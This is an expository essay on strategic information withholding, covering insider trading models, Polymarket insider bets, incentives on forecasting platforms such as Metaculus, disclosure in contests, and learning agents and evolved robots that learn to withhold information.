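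The linear rules don't depend entirely on the value being normally distributed. In *Deep Investing in Kyle's Single Period Model*, Friedrich and Teichmann (2020) trained neural networks as both the insider and the market maker. The networks learned essentially the same rules when the value came from a two-peaked distribution, but skewed distributions made them nonlinear.

### Why a lone insider takes time

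In a two-round version, the second round also takes place before v becomes public and has a new batch of noise orders of the same size. Trading more aggressively in the first round earns more right away, but it also moves the price closer to v, which leaves less to earn in the second.

A myopic insider ignores how first-round trading affects second-round profit and trades with intensity 1 in the first round. In Kyle's equations, a forward-looking insider trades with intensity 0.67 in the first round and 1.20 in the second. The first round resolves only 31% of the variance, compared with 50% under the myopic insider. If market makers correctly anticipate each strategy, the forward-looking insider expects to earn 0.878 over both rounds and the myopic insider 0.854. A gain of less than 3% is therefore enough incentive for the insider to withhold more than a third of what the public would otherwise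 have learned in the first round.

Kyle then shrinks the time between rounds toward zero, while keeping the standard deviation of total noise orders over the trading day at 1. In the limit, information enters the price at a constant rate. After a quarter of the day, the variance of v given the price has fallen by a quarter, and by the close the price equals v. The insider expects to earn 1, twice as much as in a single round.

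The rate is constant because the price impact has to be constant. If the insider expected the impact to fall later in the day, they could push the price away from the asset's value early, then trade back at better prices and make unlimited profit. If they expected it to rise, they would use up all their information immediately. Neither can happen in equilibrium. The insider's trades are small relative to the noise orders, but they consistently move the price in one direction while the noise orders tend to cancel out, so the insider determines where the price ends up.

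This insider withholds information by trading slowly but doesn't bluff. Vives (2009) explains in *Information and Learning in Markets* that the insider takes the market makers' pricing rule as given, so adding a random amount to an order would only move it away from its best size.

The slow release also depends on the information arriving all at once. Vives describes a model by Chau and Vayanos in which the insider learns something new about a company's dividends in every period. The more frequent the trading, the faster the insider reveals each piece. The price impact is the same whether they trade quickly or slowly, so even slight impatience makes it better to trade now. An agent with a steady supply of information therefore has less reason to release it slowly than an agent with a single secret.

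### Rivals who know the same thing

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives figures for a one-round market like the one above, but with two insiders who both know v. Each trades with intensity 0.71, for a total of 1.41, compared with 1 for a lone insider. Each takes into account that buying more raises their own price, but not that it also raises their rival's. Their trading resolves two-thirds of the variance, compared with half for a lone insider.

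Both would do better by holding back. At the same price impact, a cartel would trade with an intensity of 0.53 each and earn 9/8 of the competitive profit. But either member could then gain by trading more, so the agreement needs some way to punish cheating. (A later section covers learning algorithms in this market.)

With more rounds, rivalry also changes the timing, because an insider who saves information for the second round risks the other using it up in the first. If two forward-looking insiders play the two-round game above, the first round resolves 56% of the variance instead of 31%. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) shows that as the time between rounds shrinks to zero, even two insiders with exactly the same information reveal all of it immediately, while a lone insider would spread it over the whole day.

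### Rivals who know different things

Insiders rarely have the same information. In *Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others*, Foster and Viswanathan (1996) model insiders who each receive a different noisy signal of the value and learn about each other's signals from the order flow. Vives reports that in their simulations, prices reveal less when the signals are less correlated. The correlation between signals, conditional on public information, also falls over time and can become negative before trading ends.

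A simple case shows why. Let the asset's value be the sum of two insiders' signals, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.5. The sum then has variance 3, and the difference between the signals has variance 1. If both insiders trade with the same intensity, the order flow carries information about the sum but none about the difference. The signals' covariance is always a quarter of the variance of their sum minus a quarter of the variance of their difference, so it starts at (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. It reaches zero once trading has reduced the variance of the sum to 1, and after that it is negative.

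At the start, the insiders know similar things and race to trade on them. Later, most of what each still knows privately is unknown to the other. Each insider can also learn more from the order flow than the market makers can, by subtracting their own order from it. An insider who trades aggressively at this stage reveals more to the rival than to the market makers, so both become cautious and wait for the other to reveal something. The two insiders' signals therefore behave somewhat like substitutes early on and like complements later.

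Competition among insiders doesn't always make the price more informative. Vives cites a continuous-time version by Back, Cao and Willard in which, after a certain date, the price is less informative with competing insiders than with a single one. People who read the price early benefit from the competition, but that benefit may not last until the close.

### When insiders have to publish their trades

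Since 1934, US law has required company insiders to report their trades, and the reports then become public. Kyle's insider could not keep trading in the same way under such a rule, because if orders were always β times v, anyone could calculate v exactly from the first report.

Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001), in *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, worked out what happens if the insider must disclose each trade before the next round. In their equilibrium, the insider adds a random amount to every order except the last. The two-round case shows why this costs nothing. With unit variances, the price impact λ is 0.354 in both rounds. An order of x earns (v − λx)x in the first round. When the order becomes public, market makers revise their estimate of the value to 2λx. The remaining gap, v − 2λx, is worth (v − 2λx)²/(4λ) in the last round. Adding the two profits gives

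vx − λx² + v²/(4λ) − vx + λx² = v²/(4λ).

The terms involving x all cancel. The insider recovers any loss from trading in the wrong direction by trading against the misled market afterwards, so they are willing to choose at random.

The first order is 0.71v plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.71, which gives it the same variance as the noise traders' orders. The random noise makes the insider trade in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. This is bluffing in the strict sense, and the disclosure rule causes it. With ten rounds, by the formulas in Vives, information accounts for only a tenth of the first order's variance, and about 40% of first trades go the wrong way.

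Even so, Huddart and colleagues find that disclosure speeds up price discovery and lowers the insider's profit. The two-round game has these values:

| Insiders | Variance unresolved before round 2 | Variance unresolved in the closing price | Insiders' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, myopic | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| One, forward-looking | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Two, forward-looking, with the same information | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
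| One, forward-looking, who must disclose trades | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

The public learns more from the insider who must disclose than from the one who need not, even though the first bluffs a quarter of the time and the second never does. How often an agent misleads is therefore a poor measure of how much it keeps secret.

### Mail boats and East India stock

It is hard to check whether real insiders respond to the incentives these models identify, because researchers usually don't know who had private information or how long it stayed private. Koudijs (2013), in *'Those Who Know Most'*, found an unusually clear case in eighteenth-century shipping.

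In the 1770s and 1780s, investors traded shares in the English East India Company in both London and Amsterdam. Nearly all the relevant news came from London and crossed the North Sea on official mail boats that left on Wednesdays and Saturdays. The journey to Amsterdam usually took four days, counting the day of departure. Bad winds delayed about a third of the crossings, once by 17 days. The boats carried both newspapers and private letters, and no law banned insider trading.

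In December 1772, Thomas Walpole, a London banker and Member of Parliament, wrote one such letter to the Amsterdam bank Hope & Co, saying that "those who know most think the stock will fall". He told the bank to go on selling with its "usual dexterity". Koudijs takes this to mean that the bank had to avoid selling too conspicuously. The price in Amsterdam fell from 169.5 to 157.5 by January 4, and the bank later credited Walpole with a profit of about £679.

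Koudijs collected prices for 1771–77 and 1783–87, when continental Europe was at peace and few other events moved the shares. After a boat left London, prices there kept moving, but traders in Amsterdam couldn't see the changes until the next boat arrived. Amsterdam prices still moved in step with these unreported changes, as one would expect if insiders in both cities were gradually trading on the same secrets. If insiders had used all their information as soon as it arrived, this should not have happened. Koudijs estimates that private information took about two weeks to be fully reflected in the price.

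The next boat would bring news that revealed part of the inside information, so its arrival acted as a deadline. Koudijs used the sailing schedule and the wind to estimate when traders expected the boat. When they expected it within 3.5 days, prices in Amsterdam just after the previous boat's arrival moved about twice as closely with those in London as when they expected it later. This is the direction the theory predicts. In the two-round game above, an insider trades with intensity 0.67 when a second round is certain and 1 when there is none.

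The wind had nothing to do with the East India Company's prospects, so this comes close to an experiment on the incentive. It is good evidence that insiders withheld information for longer when they had longer to profit from it. Koudijs also found that prices moved together just as much when the wind made crossings very difficult, which suggests that unofficial boats weren't carrying the news. Nor did the price changes reverse, as they normally would if large trades made for unrelated reasons had moved both markets. The main weakness is that the evidence comes from market prices. Only a few letters and account books show what individual insiders did.

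### Late bets on Polymarket

Polymarket, by contrast, records every trade on a public blockchain, but the accounts are anonymous, so researchers can only guess what their owners knew.

In the hours before the US-Israeli strike on Iran on February 28, 2026, six newly created accounts bought shares that would pay out if the United States struck Iran by that day. Mitts and Ofir (2026) report in *From Iran to Taylor Swift* that the accounts paid as little as 10 cents a share and together made about $1.2 million. One account placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike.

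In April 2026, US prosecutors brought the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. According to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), they charged Gannon Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant, with using classified information about a US operation in Venezuela to make about $409,881 in thirteen trades.

The Iran purchases came much later than Kyle's theory would suggest for somebody who had known the plan for days. The buyers may have learned of it only that day, or they may have feared that early purchases would attract attention or that the plan would change. Waiting can also be cheaper, because the price of a contract on whether something will happen by a given date tends to fall as the days pass without the event. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) found that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts of this kind.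 If traders think a strike is equally likely every day, a contract that costs 20 cents with a week left should cost about 3 cents with a day left. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) found that the February 28 contract traded at 20 cents a week before the strike and at 7 cents the day before. Someone who knew the date all along would have gained by waiting, as long as nobody else bought first.

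The late trades show that suspected insiders bought at the last minute. They may have held their information until then or only just learned it, and it is impossible to tell which without knowing when they got it.

Fan and colleagues also looked at the broader pattern, using all 1.24 billion Polymarket trades up to September 2026. They identified 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as strikes and ceasefires, and searched for the first public report of each. Then they checked how often the most traded contract on the event already had a price of at least 50 cents:

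| Time before the first report | Geopolitical events | Central-bank decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 43% | 98% |
| One day | 56% | 100% |
| Six hours | 64% | – |
| One minute | 78% | – |

For military strikes, the median price one day before the report was still only 32 cents. Much of the price movement came in the last hours, which is consistent with insiders trading late. Fan and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that their searches may have missed some earlier reports.

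In the same study, Fan and colleagues tested whether any group of accounts revealed the date in advance through its trades. They estimated that 1.4% to 3.8% of the accounts they tested had real skill at betting on when events would happen, and the top 1% of accounts with timing profits took 80% of those profits. But knowing what skilled, new or very large accounts had bought in the previous 24 hours did not improve predictions based on current prices.

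That result is consistent with insider trading. In Kyle's model, the price already reflects everything that market makers can infer from past orders, so those orders provide no further information even while an insider is trading. The result suggests that an outsider can't learn the date of the next strike simply by following suspicious accounts.

Estimates of how much insider trading takes place vary with the method. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* cites work by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who tested 1.72 million accounts against what luck alone would produce. They classed 3.14% as informed and flagged 1,950 as possibly trading on non-public information. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts reports more than 210,000 suspicious bets over two years, with a win rate of nearly 70% and profits of $143 million. *Polymarket-v1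 Database* (2026) classed trades as informed if they were large and came first, but these were right only 52.3% of the time, against a baseline of 50.2%. Size seems to be a weak sign of inside knowledge, as one would expect if insiders try to blend in with other traders.

Polymarket's public ledger resembles the disclosure rule that Huddart and colleagues studied, except that their market makers know whose trade they are looking at. On Polymarket an insider can open a new account, so the public sees the order but does not know that an insider placed it. This may be why the accounts in the Iran case were new, and why their owners could buy openly instead of mixing in misleading trades.

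All of this research covers Polymarket. Its results may not hold for Kalshi, a rival exchange regulated by the US federal government. Kalshi traders have to identify themselves, so an insider would find it harder to start again under a new name.

### From traders to scored forecasters

A market scoring rule doesn't need noise traders, because the market's patron pays for any improvement in the prediction. A trader therefore expects the same profit from a correct report even if everyone knows that the trader is informed. In Kyle's model, the insider would earn nothing without noise traders, because market makers could infer the insider's information from the orders.

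This removes the lone insider's reason to trade slowly. If nobody else trades, a forecaster who moves the market in ten small steps earns exactly as much as one who makes the same move in a single step, because the intermediate terms in the payments cancel. Kyle's insider gains from spreading trades out because each round brings new noise traders to profit from, whereas a scored forecaster gains from delay only if other people's reports change in the meantime.

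The final trade differs too. In a single round, Kyle's insider leaves half the variance unresolved because one price applies to the whole order. A market scoring rule in effect prices every small step of a move separately, so the last trader keeps trading until the price matches their belief.

A forward-looking trader has more to lose by waiting when rivals have the same information, and less to gain when a deadline is near. Both effects should also hold for forecasters who compete for a score, since neither depends on who provides the money.

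Forecasters also have a harder time hiding what they know than traders do. An insider in a noisy market can trade on information gradually, and market makers will mistake some of that trading for noise. On a forecasting platform that shows every report under its author's name, even a small honest update can reveal to attentive rivals most of what the forecaster knows. A forecaster who wants to protect an advantage has to stay silent or mislead, unless the platform hides reports until it has scored them.

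## Does scoring forecasters against each other stop them from sharing?

Suppose a platform pays each of two forecasters, A and B, the other's Brier loss minus their own. A has evidence that correctly puts an event's probability at 0.9. B, who hasn't seen the evidence, believes 0.6. If both report what they believe, A's expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and B's is 0.09 + (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.18, so A expects to lead by 0.09. That changes if A talks to B before they report:

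| What A tells B | B's report | A's expected loss | B's expected loss | A's expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Part of the evidence | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| All of the evidence | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Something false | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

A's own expected loss is the same in every row, so telling B everything does not hurt A under an absolute score. Under the relative score, it eliminates A's lead. Even moving B two-thirds of the way to the truth removes eight-ninths of the lead, because the Brier penalty grows with the square of the error. A does better under the relative score by misleading B than by staying silent.

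The relative score is proper, so A still does best by reporting 0.9 in every row. But A has a reason not to explain the forecast to anyone.

An absolute score doesn't reward A for sharing either, and writing up evidence takes time. But B might reply with evidence of their own or point out a mistake. A would keep the full benefit of that reply under an absolute score, but would first have to give up their lead over B under a relative one.

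When A has many rivals, sharing hurts A's relative score more if more of them hear the information. Suppose A faces 100 rivals who all believe 0.6, and the platform compares A's loss with their average. A public comment that convinces everyone reduces A's advantage by the full 0.09. Telling one friend lowers the rivals' average loss by only 0.0009, so A gains from a private swap whenever the friend's information reduces A's own loss by more than that. A big tournament with relative scores therefore discourages public comments much more than private conversations.

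Absolute scores can also discourage forecasters from sharing what they know if a platform ranks them by their average loss on questions they choose themselves. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that a forecaster may then do best to skip a question even when they know the exact probability. For example, someone with an average loss of 0.09 who knows that an event has a 30% chance expects a loss of 0.21 on it, which would raise their average loss. Averaging relative scores causes a similar problem. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows that the event won't happen, saying so gains at most 0.005 on either version of the Brier score. Good forecasters had average leads of 0.05 or more, so answering would lower their average. Adding up relative scores instead of averaging them removes this problem.

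### Exaggerating to win a prize

Prizes for the top few places distort the forecast itself. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes 0.8, a rival believes 0.9, and whoever scores better on a single event wins the prize. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only when the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first forecaster reports 0.95 instead, they win whenever the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. Under a relative Brier score without a prize, the same exaggeration would lower their expected payment by (0.95 − 0.8)² = 0.0225.

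Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) analysed a game between two forecasters who care about both their own proper score and a bonus for beating the other. As Witkowski and colleagues summarise the result, forecasters who care about rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that if a contest picks its winner without using chance, honesty can't always be strictly the best strategy.

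People do act on this incentive. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 US college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen estimated the size of the effect by simulating a five-question tournament under Metaculus' scoring rule at the time. One forecaster knew the true probability distribution for every question and competed against 30 others of varying skill. When this forecaster reported honestly, they finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not far above the 9.7% expected by luck among 31 equal players. Optimally distorting their forecast on one question raised the figure to 16.2%, and doing so on two questions raised it to 17.3%. With about ten questions in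 the tournament, most of the gain from distorting one forecast disappeared.

Longer tournaments therefore weaken the incentive to exaggerate, because luck matters less, but they don't reduce the lead a forecaster loses by sharing. A forecaster with evidence like A's on each of 300 questions would give up a lead of 0.09 on every question by publishing all of it.

A prize based on rank also discourages sharing. If A and B compete for one prize on a single event and both report honestly, A wins 90% of the time without sharing. If A tells B everything, they tie and a coin toss decides the winner, so A's chance falls to 50%.

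Exaggerating and withholding affect the crowd's forecast differently. According to Witkowski and colleagues, Lichtendahl and others showed in 2013 that when forecasters have both shared and private information, a simple average of their strategic forecasts can be more accurate than an average of honest ones. The average of honest forecasts gives too much weight to the shared information, and exaggeration partly corrects this. Better ways of combining forecasts can make better use of honest reports, but no averaging method can recover evidence that a forecaster leaves out altogether.

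### Who commented on Metaculus?

Sempere and Lawsen argue that competing to be more accurate than others discourages forecasters from sharing information, and from being truthful when they do share it. They suggest this may be one reason most forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, had blank comments.

Their most direct evidence is a statement from one of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus, who had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, "due to realizing that it's better for me not to share." The forecaster learned to withhold through experience with the reward. This is one person's account, but it connects the withholding to the incentive, which a count of comments can't do.

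Sempere and Lawsen also counted how often each of the top ten forecasters commented on the questions they forecast. The rates were 0.7%, 1.5%, 5.5%, 6%, 6%, 12%, 15%, 16%, 21% and 60%, with a median of 9%. They supposed that the rates would be higher without the incentive to keep quiet.

That may be true, but the rates don't show it. Writing comments takes work, and a busy forecaster may skip it under any scoring rule. Many of the forecasts may also have contained no private information, and someone who mostly follows the crowd has little to withhold. At the time, Metaculus ranked people by points, which rewarded forecasting on many questions. One of the two authors, himself a top-50 forecaster, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the crowd's median. At least one member of the top ten had done worse per question than the crowd.

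A better test would compare the same people's comments in tournaments that use relative scores and tournaments that use absolute scores, with similar questions and prizes. Sempere and Lawsen had no such comparison.

They also describe how a leaderboard could fill with secretive people even if nobody changed their behaviour. Suppose some forecasters share out of generosity and others don't. Those who don't share still benefit from the sharers' comments, so the sharers fall in the rankings over time. Generous forecasters who foresee this may stop commenting or share only among themselves. An observer who saw little sharing at the top might then conclude that successful forecasters had learned to withhold, when the ranking had merely selected people who never shared. The forecaster with the 60% rate shows that a frequent commenter could still reach the top ten.

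Organisers can require comments more easily than they can require useful ones. After a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize pool attracted very few forecasts in its first round, the organisers required at least three comments from each participant. Sempere and Lawsen note that participants still knew that sharing insights would reduce their expected winnings.

They found no urgent problem with deliberately false information on forecasting platforms, which were small and offered modest prizes. Their cautionary example comes from PredictIt, a political betting site. In 2017 an unknown group calling itself Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The next day, shares in Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to 63 before finishing at 70. The political scientist Michael McDonald suspected that the group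 mainly wanted attention, with trading profits a secondary motive. The case shows that a fake poll can move a price, but it doesn't show that a payment rule caused anyone to fake the poll.

### What a forecast reveals without a comment

Sempere and Lawsen point out that Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, a platform focused on security and technology, showed each forecaster's probabilities. If a forecaster with a good record entered 100% and wrote nothing, others could infer that they knew something.

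Even a forecaster with no information can gain an advantage by copying others. Suppose two rivals forecast 0.4 and 0.8, and a newcomer enters their average, 0.6. If the event happens, the rivals lose 0.36 and 0.04, or 0.20 on average, and the newcomer loses 0.16. If it doesn't happen, they lose 0.16 and 0.64, or 0.40 on average, and the newcomer loses 0.36. Either way, the newcomer beats the rivals' average by 0.04. This lead equals the variance of the rivals' forecasts, so the newcomer always has one when they disagree. Sempere and Lawsen add that people who copy the crowd this way rarely update, which makes the crowd's forecast slower to respond to news.

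Whether a forecaster who fears being copied should wait depends on whether the platform averages scores over time or counts only the closing forecast. Suppose a question stays open for ten days. A believes the probability is 0.9, while B forecasts 0.6 and copies any forecast from A one day after it appears. Metaculus' Peer score is 100 times the difference between the two forecasters' natural-log scores, so A expects a score of 22.6 while A is at 0.9 and B is still at 0.6. If the platform averages the score over the ten days, A expects 2.3 whether A forecasts on the first day or the last, because the lead lasts one day either way. If only the closing forecast counts, A expects 22.6 from forecasting on the last day and nothing from forecasting earlier.

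Averaging scores over time therefore removes A's reason to wait, and gives A a reason to hurry if rivals copy slowly or the evidence might come out anyway. Scoring only the final forecast strongly rewards delay, unless the platform hides forecasts until the question closes.

Time averages can go wrong in another way. In 2021, according to Sempere and Lawsen, Good Judgment Open averaged scores only over the days until a question resolved. They imagine an event that has a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks and otherwise can't happen, although the question stays open for a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole average. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who enters p for those weeks and 0 afterwards has an expected loss of

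0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

which is smallest when p is about 0.74. A forecaster who believes 10% should therefore report 74%. Metaculus avoids this by giving a score of zero to the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date and including those days in the average.

### Platform rules in 2025 and 2026

Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament participants by Peer scores, which compare forecasters with each other individually. Each person's total is the sum of their Peer scores, and skipped questions count as zero. The old score compared forecasters with the crowd's median. Metaculus explained that many participants had found it demoralising because it was so often negative, and thanked Sempere for first suggesting the idea behind the new score.

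The change did not reduce what forecasters lose by sharing. Peer scores add up to zero on every question, so if all participants pooled their evidence and agreed on an excellent forecast, each would score zero. The prize formula increases the loss, because a participant's share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of their total, and negative totals earn nothing. A forecaster whose comments reduce their total by 10% loses about 19% of their prize, and more once rivals' totals rise. Metaculus describes the formula as essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions, but this applies to the honesty of forecasts, not to what people say in the comments.

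Metaculus displays a crowd forecast, a median weighted toward recent forecasts, so one person's update usually moves it very little. On many tournament questions, it hides this median at first to stop people from copying it. Some questions use a spot score, which counts only the forecast standing at one moment. By default, that is when the median becomes visible, so copying it can't improve a forecaster's spot score.

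Metaculus's competition rules, last revised in June 2025, allow each person only one entry, bar people from competing as a team under one account, and require forecasts to be the participant's own work. The ban on multiple entries also blocks another way to manipulate a relative score. Sempere and Lawsen note that someone could enter bad forecasts from several puppet accounts to make their main account look better by comparison.

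Contests can also set a single deadline. Astral Codex Ten's blog announcement of the *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* said that the $10,000 prize pool would be awarded based on forecasts as they stood on January 17. Participants could keep updating for the rest of the year, but only for the site's leaderboards. Publishing evidence after the deadline therefore couldn't reduce anyone's chance of a prize, even though many questions wouldn't resolve for months.

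Some prizes reward explanations directly. The Metaculus Cup divided a $5,000 pool between accurate forecasts and the ten best comments, and well-reasoned comments could win even if their conclusions were wrong.

### Tournaments for AI forecasters

Metaculus hides more in its tournaments for bots, which are AI systems that forecast without human help. When the series began in 2024, Metaculus opened each question for 24 hours, hid the crowd's forecast, and scored only the forecast standing at the end. A bot's forecast counted only if the bot also submitted its reasoning, which Metaculus published only after the question closed. So a bot gained nothing by delaying its forecast, and explaining the forecast didn't help its rivals on that question.

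The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots, 297 scored questions and a $50,000 prize pool. Metaculus ranked the bots by the sum of their spot Peer scores, which rewards answering as many questions as possible. One bot, futuresearch, had an average score that would have put it in the top five, but it answered only 51 questions and came 41st. Ten professional human forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. The median forecast of the best bots was almost as accurate as the professionals', trailing by 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead.

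When a bot's reasoning is published after a question closes, rivals can no longer use its evidence to forecast that question, but its method could still help them in the next tournament. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* requires bots to post reasoning with every forecast, and their makers to share either the code or a description and to let Metaculus inspect the code. For the summer tournament, Metaculus (2026) also made prizes conditional on completing surveys about how the bots work.

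A maker who wants to protect a method can describe it and keep the code private. In the spring tournament, the highest-ranked bot with public code came 11th. Metaculus published a description of the winner's system, including which models and search tools it used, but the code stayed private. The makers of the top ten may have withheld their code to protect an advantage, or for commercial reasons unrelated to the tournament. The 11th-placed bot still finished ahead of more than 150 others, so sharing code didn't prevent a good result.

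These incentives affect the bots' makers, and they affect the language model inside a bot only if someone trains or selects it on the scores. Metaculus ranks AI models on a leaderboard by head-to-head Peer scores, but each model runs with a fixed prompt, so if one explains its forecasts poorly, the cause isn't an incentive to protect its rank.

### Contests to build a better model

Contests for software and machine learning have the same problem, but with larger pieces of information. When an entrant publishes a data set, a half-working program or a new technique, rivals can build on it.

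The effect depends on what the contest rewards. The shared-model contests that Chen and Waggoner analyse pay for each reduction in test error, so they reward early or late entry just as a market scoring rule does. Suppose two entrants are estimating a number with a prior variance of 1, and each holds one independent measurement with an error variance of 1. The first measurement submitted cuts the expected squared error from 1 to 1/2 and earns 0.50. The second cuts it from 1/2 to 1/3 and earns 0.17, so each entrant wants to go first.

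Now suppose the number is the product of two unknown signs, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and each entrant knows one sign. Knowing one sign leaves the expected squared error at 1, while knowing both reduces it to zero. The second entrant to use their sign therefore earns the whole reward, so each wants to wait.

As in prediction markets, this reasoning assumes that entrants can work out from a submitted model what its author knew. A published data set meets this condition easily, but a trained model may not.

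Contests such as Kaggle's instead award prizes by final ranking, so publishing a partial solution early earns nothing by itself, even when entrants' information overlaps. Entrants also have no reason to rush to publish before a rival does, unless being first brings some other kind of credit.

### An experiment with compulsory disclosure

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested what happens when a contest forces everyone to share. They recruited 733 programmers and data scientists through TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. The task, from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program that annotates genetic sequences quickly and accurately. An automatic test scored every submission.

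The researchers put participants with similar skill ratings into sets of three, then randomly assigned one person from each set to each of three groups of about 244 people. In the closed group, nobody could see other people's programs during the two-week contest, but everyone could see the scores and rankings. In the open group, everyone could see each submission and its code immediately. The mixed group was closed for the first week and open for the second.

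The closed group's top five shared $1,000 each week. In the open group, the top five shared $500, and another $500 went to the people whose earlier programs the winners said they had used.

| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct technical approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
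| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Openness reduced effort and improved the best results. The open group made 69% fewer submissions than the closed group, and its active members reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with 14.1. Of the 33 people who submitted programs in the open group, 30 also studied other people's programs, each looking at about 34. Their scores rose together as they converged on a few successful approaches. People in the closed group tried a wider range of approaches and put a lot of work into unsuccessful ones. The open group's median score was slightly lower than the closed group's, so the gains from openness were among the top scorers.

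Boudreau and Lakhani call this a trade-off between incentives and reuse, and they warn against assuming that open contests always produce better solutions. On a problem where the first good approach is a dead end, converging on it could have hurt the open group. Each group ran only once, but the mixed group supports the main pattern because it falls between the other two on participation, submissions, approaches and best score.

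The experiment doesn't directly measure withholding, because participants in the open group couldn't submit a program without revealing it, though they could delay submitting. The number of submissions per active person fell by more than half, from 6.9 to 3.0, while reported hours fell by only 29%. Boudreau and Lakhani suggest that some people may have held back submissions to avoid helping rivals, even though this meant giving up feedback on their own work. But participants could also learn from other people's scores and test fewer programs themselves, which would make submissions fall more than hours even if nobody was holding back.

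The open group may have put in less effort because its programs were available to rivals or because its prizes for the best programs were half as large. A contest that kept the prizes equal and let entrants choose whether to publish would separate these causes and show how many people withhold when they are free to share.

Relative pay can also change how much information people gather. In *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024) asked laboratory participants to predict whether most of 15 face-down cards were red or green. Participants could gather evidence first, at a cost. When they knew nothing about their peers, those who competed for pay gathered more evidence than those whose pay depended only on their own results. When they could see both what their peers did and how well it worked, the competitors gathered less. Platforms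 that hide forecasts during a contest may therefore encourage more research as well as prevent copying.

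## Do learning algorithms discover withholding on their own?

The Metaculus forecaster who stopped commenting understood why staying silent was to their advantage. A learning algorithm can come to withhold information without that understanding, because it tries actions and repeats those that led to higher rewards. Whether it does so depends on which actions it tries, which agents it trains against and which rewards it counts.

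### What training has to include

Take the earlier market in which an event happens only if two private bits are both 1. Alice trades, Bob trades, and Alice trades again. Suppose Alice is now a learning program that compares two ways to begin, trading honestly and leaving the price alone. Her average reward, in bits, depends on how she is trained:

| Training conditions | Honest first trade | Waiting |
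|---|---|---|
| Bob learns from Alice's price, and both her trades count | 0.311 | 0.500 |
| Bob learns from Alice's price, but only her current trade counts | 0.311 | 0 |
| Bob ignores Alice's price, and both her trades count | 0.811 | 0.500 |

Waiting earns a higher reward only in the top row. In the middle row, training credits the first trade only with its own profit, so the program becomes a myopic agent and reveals its bit. Most algorithms control how much later profit counts with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step into the future. If one step separates Alice's two trades, waiting earns more when the factor is above 0.311/0.5, or about 0.62.

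In the bottom row, Bob trades on his own bit whatever Alice does. Being honest therefore doesn't reduce what Alice earns later, and she earns 0.311 on the first trade and 0.5 on the last. An agent that trains against such rivals learns to disclose, even if withholding would earn it more against the rivals it meets afterwards.

The program also has to try waiting and follow it with a good final trade. An honest first trade earns a reward whatever Alice does next, while waiting earns one only if she comes back and uses both bits. If she does so less than 62% of the time and otherwise leaves the price alone, waiting earns less than an honest first trade. An algorithm that quickly drops poorly performing options may then abandon waiting, even though waiting followed by a good final trade would earn more.

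### Robots that stopped signalling

An early demonstration used evolution, which can serve as a crude learning algorithm. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, simulated groups of ten robots in a three-metre square arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources emitted red light, so the robots could tell them apart only from very close. A robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. It could also emit blue light that the others could see.

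The highest-scoring 20% of robots passed their genes, with random mutations, to the next generation. This setup meets all the conditions above. A robot's score covered its whole trial, so it included the later effects of its signals. The other robots also evolved and could respond to the light, and mutation provided the exploration.

At first the robots emitted blue light at random. As they became better at finding food, they gathered around it, and their light led other robots there. But only eight of the ten could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away. The amount of information in the light peaked in generation 16 and then fell steeply, because the robots began to emit less light, especially near the food. By the last ten of 500 generations, 61.5% of the robots never emitted light near the food.

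In a comparison experiment, the robots had to emit light at random half the time. They stayed strongly attracted to blue light, with an average response of 0.2 on a scale where 0 is indifference, compared with 0.06 when light emission could evolve. The comparison shows that the robots' control over their light caused the loss of information, but not that crowding was the reason, since robots competed for food in both experiments. A third condition with room for all ten robots at the food would have been a useful test of crowding.

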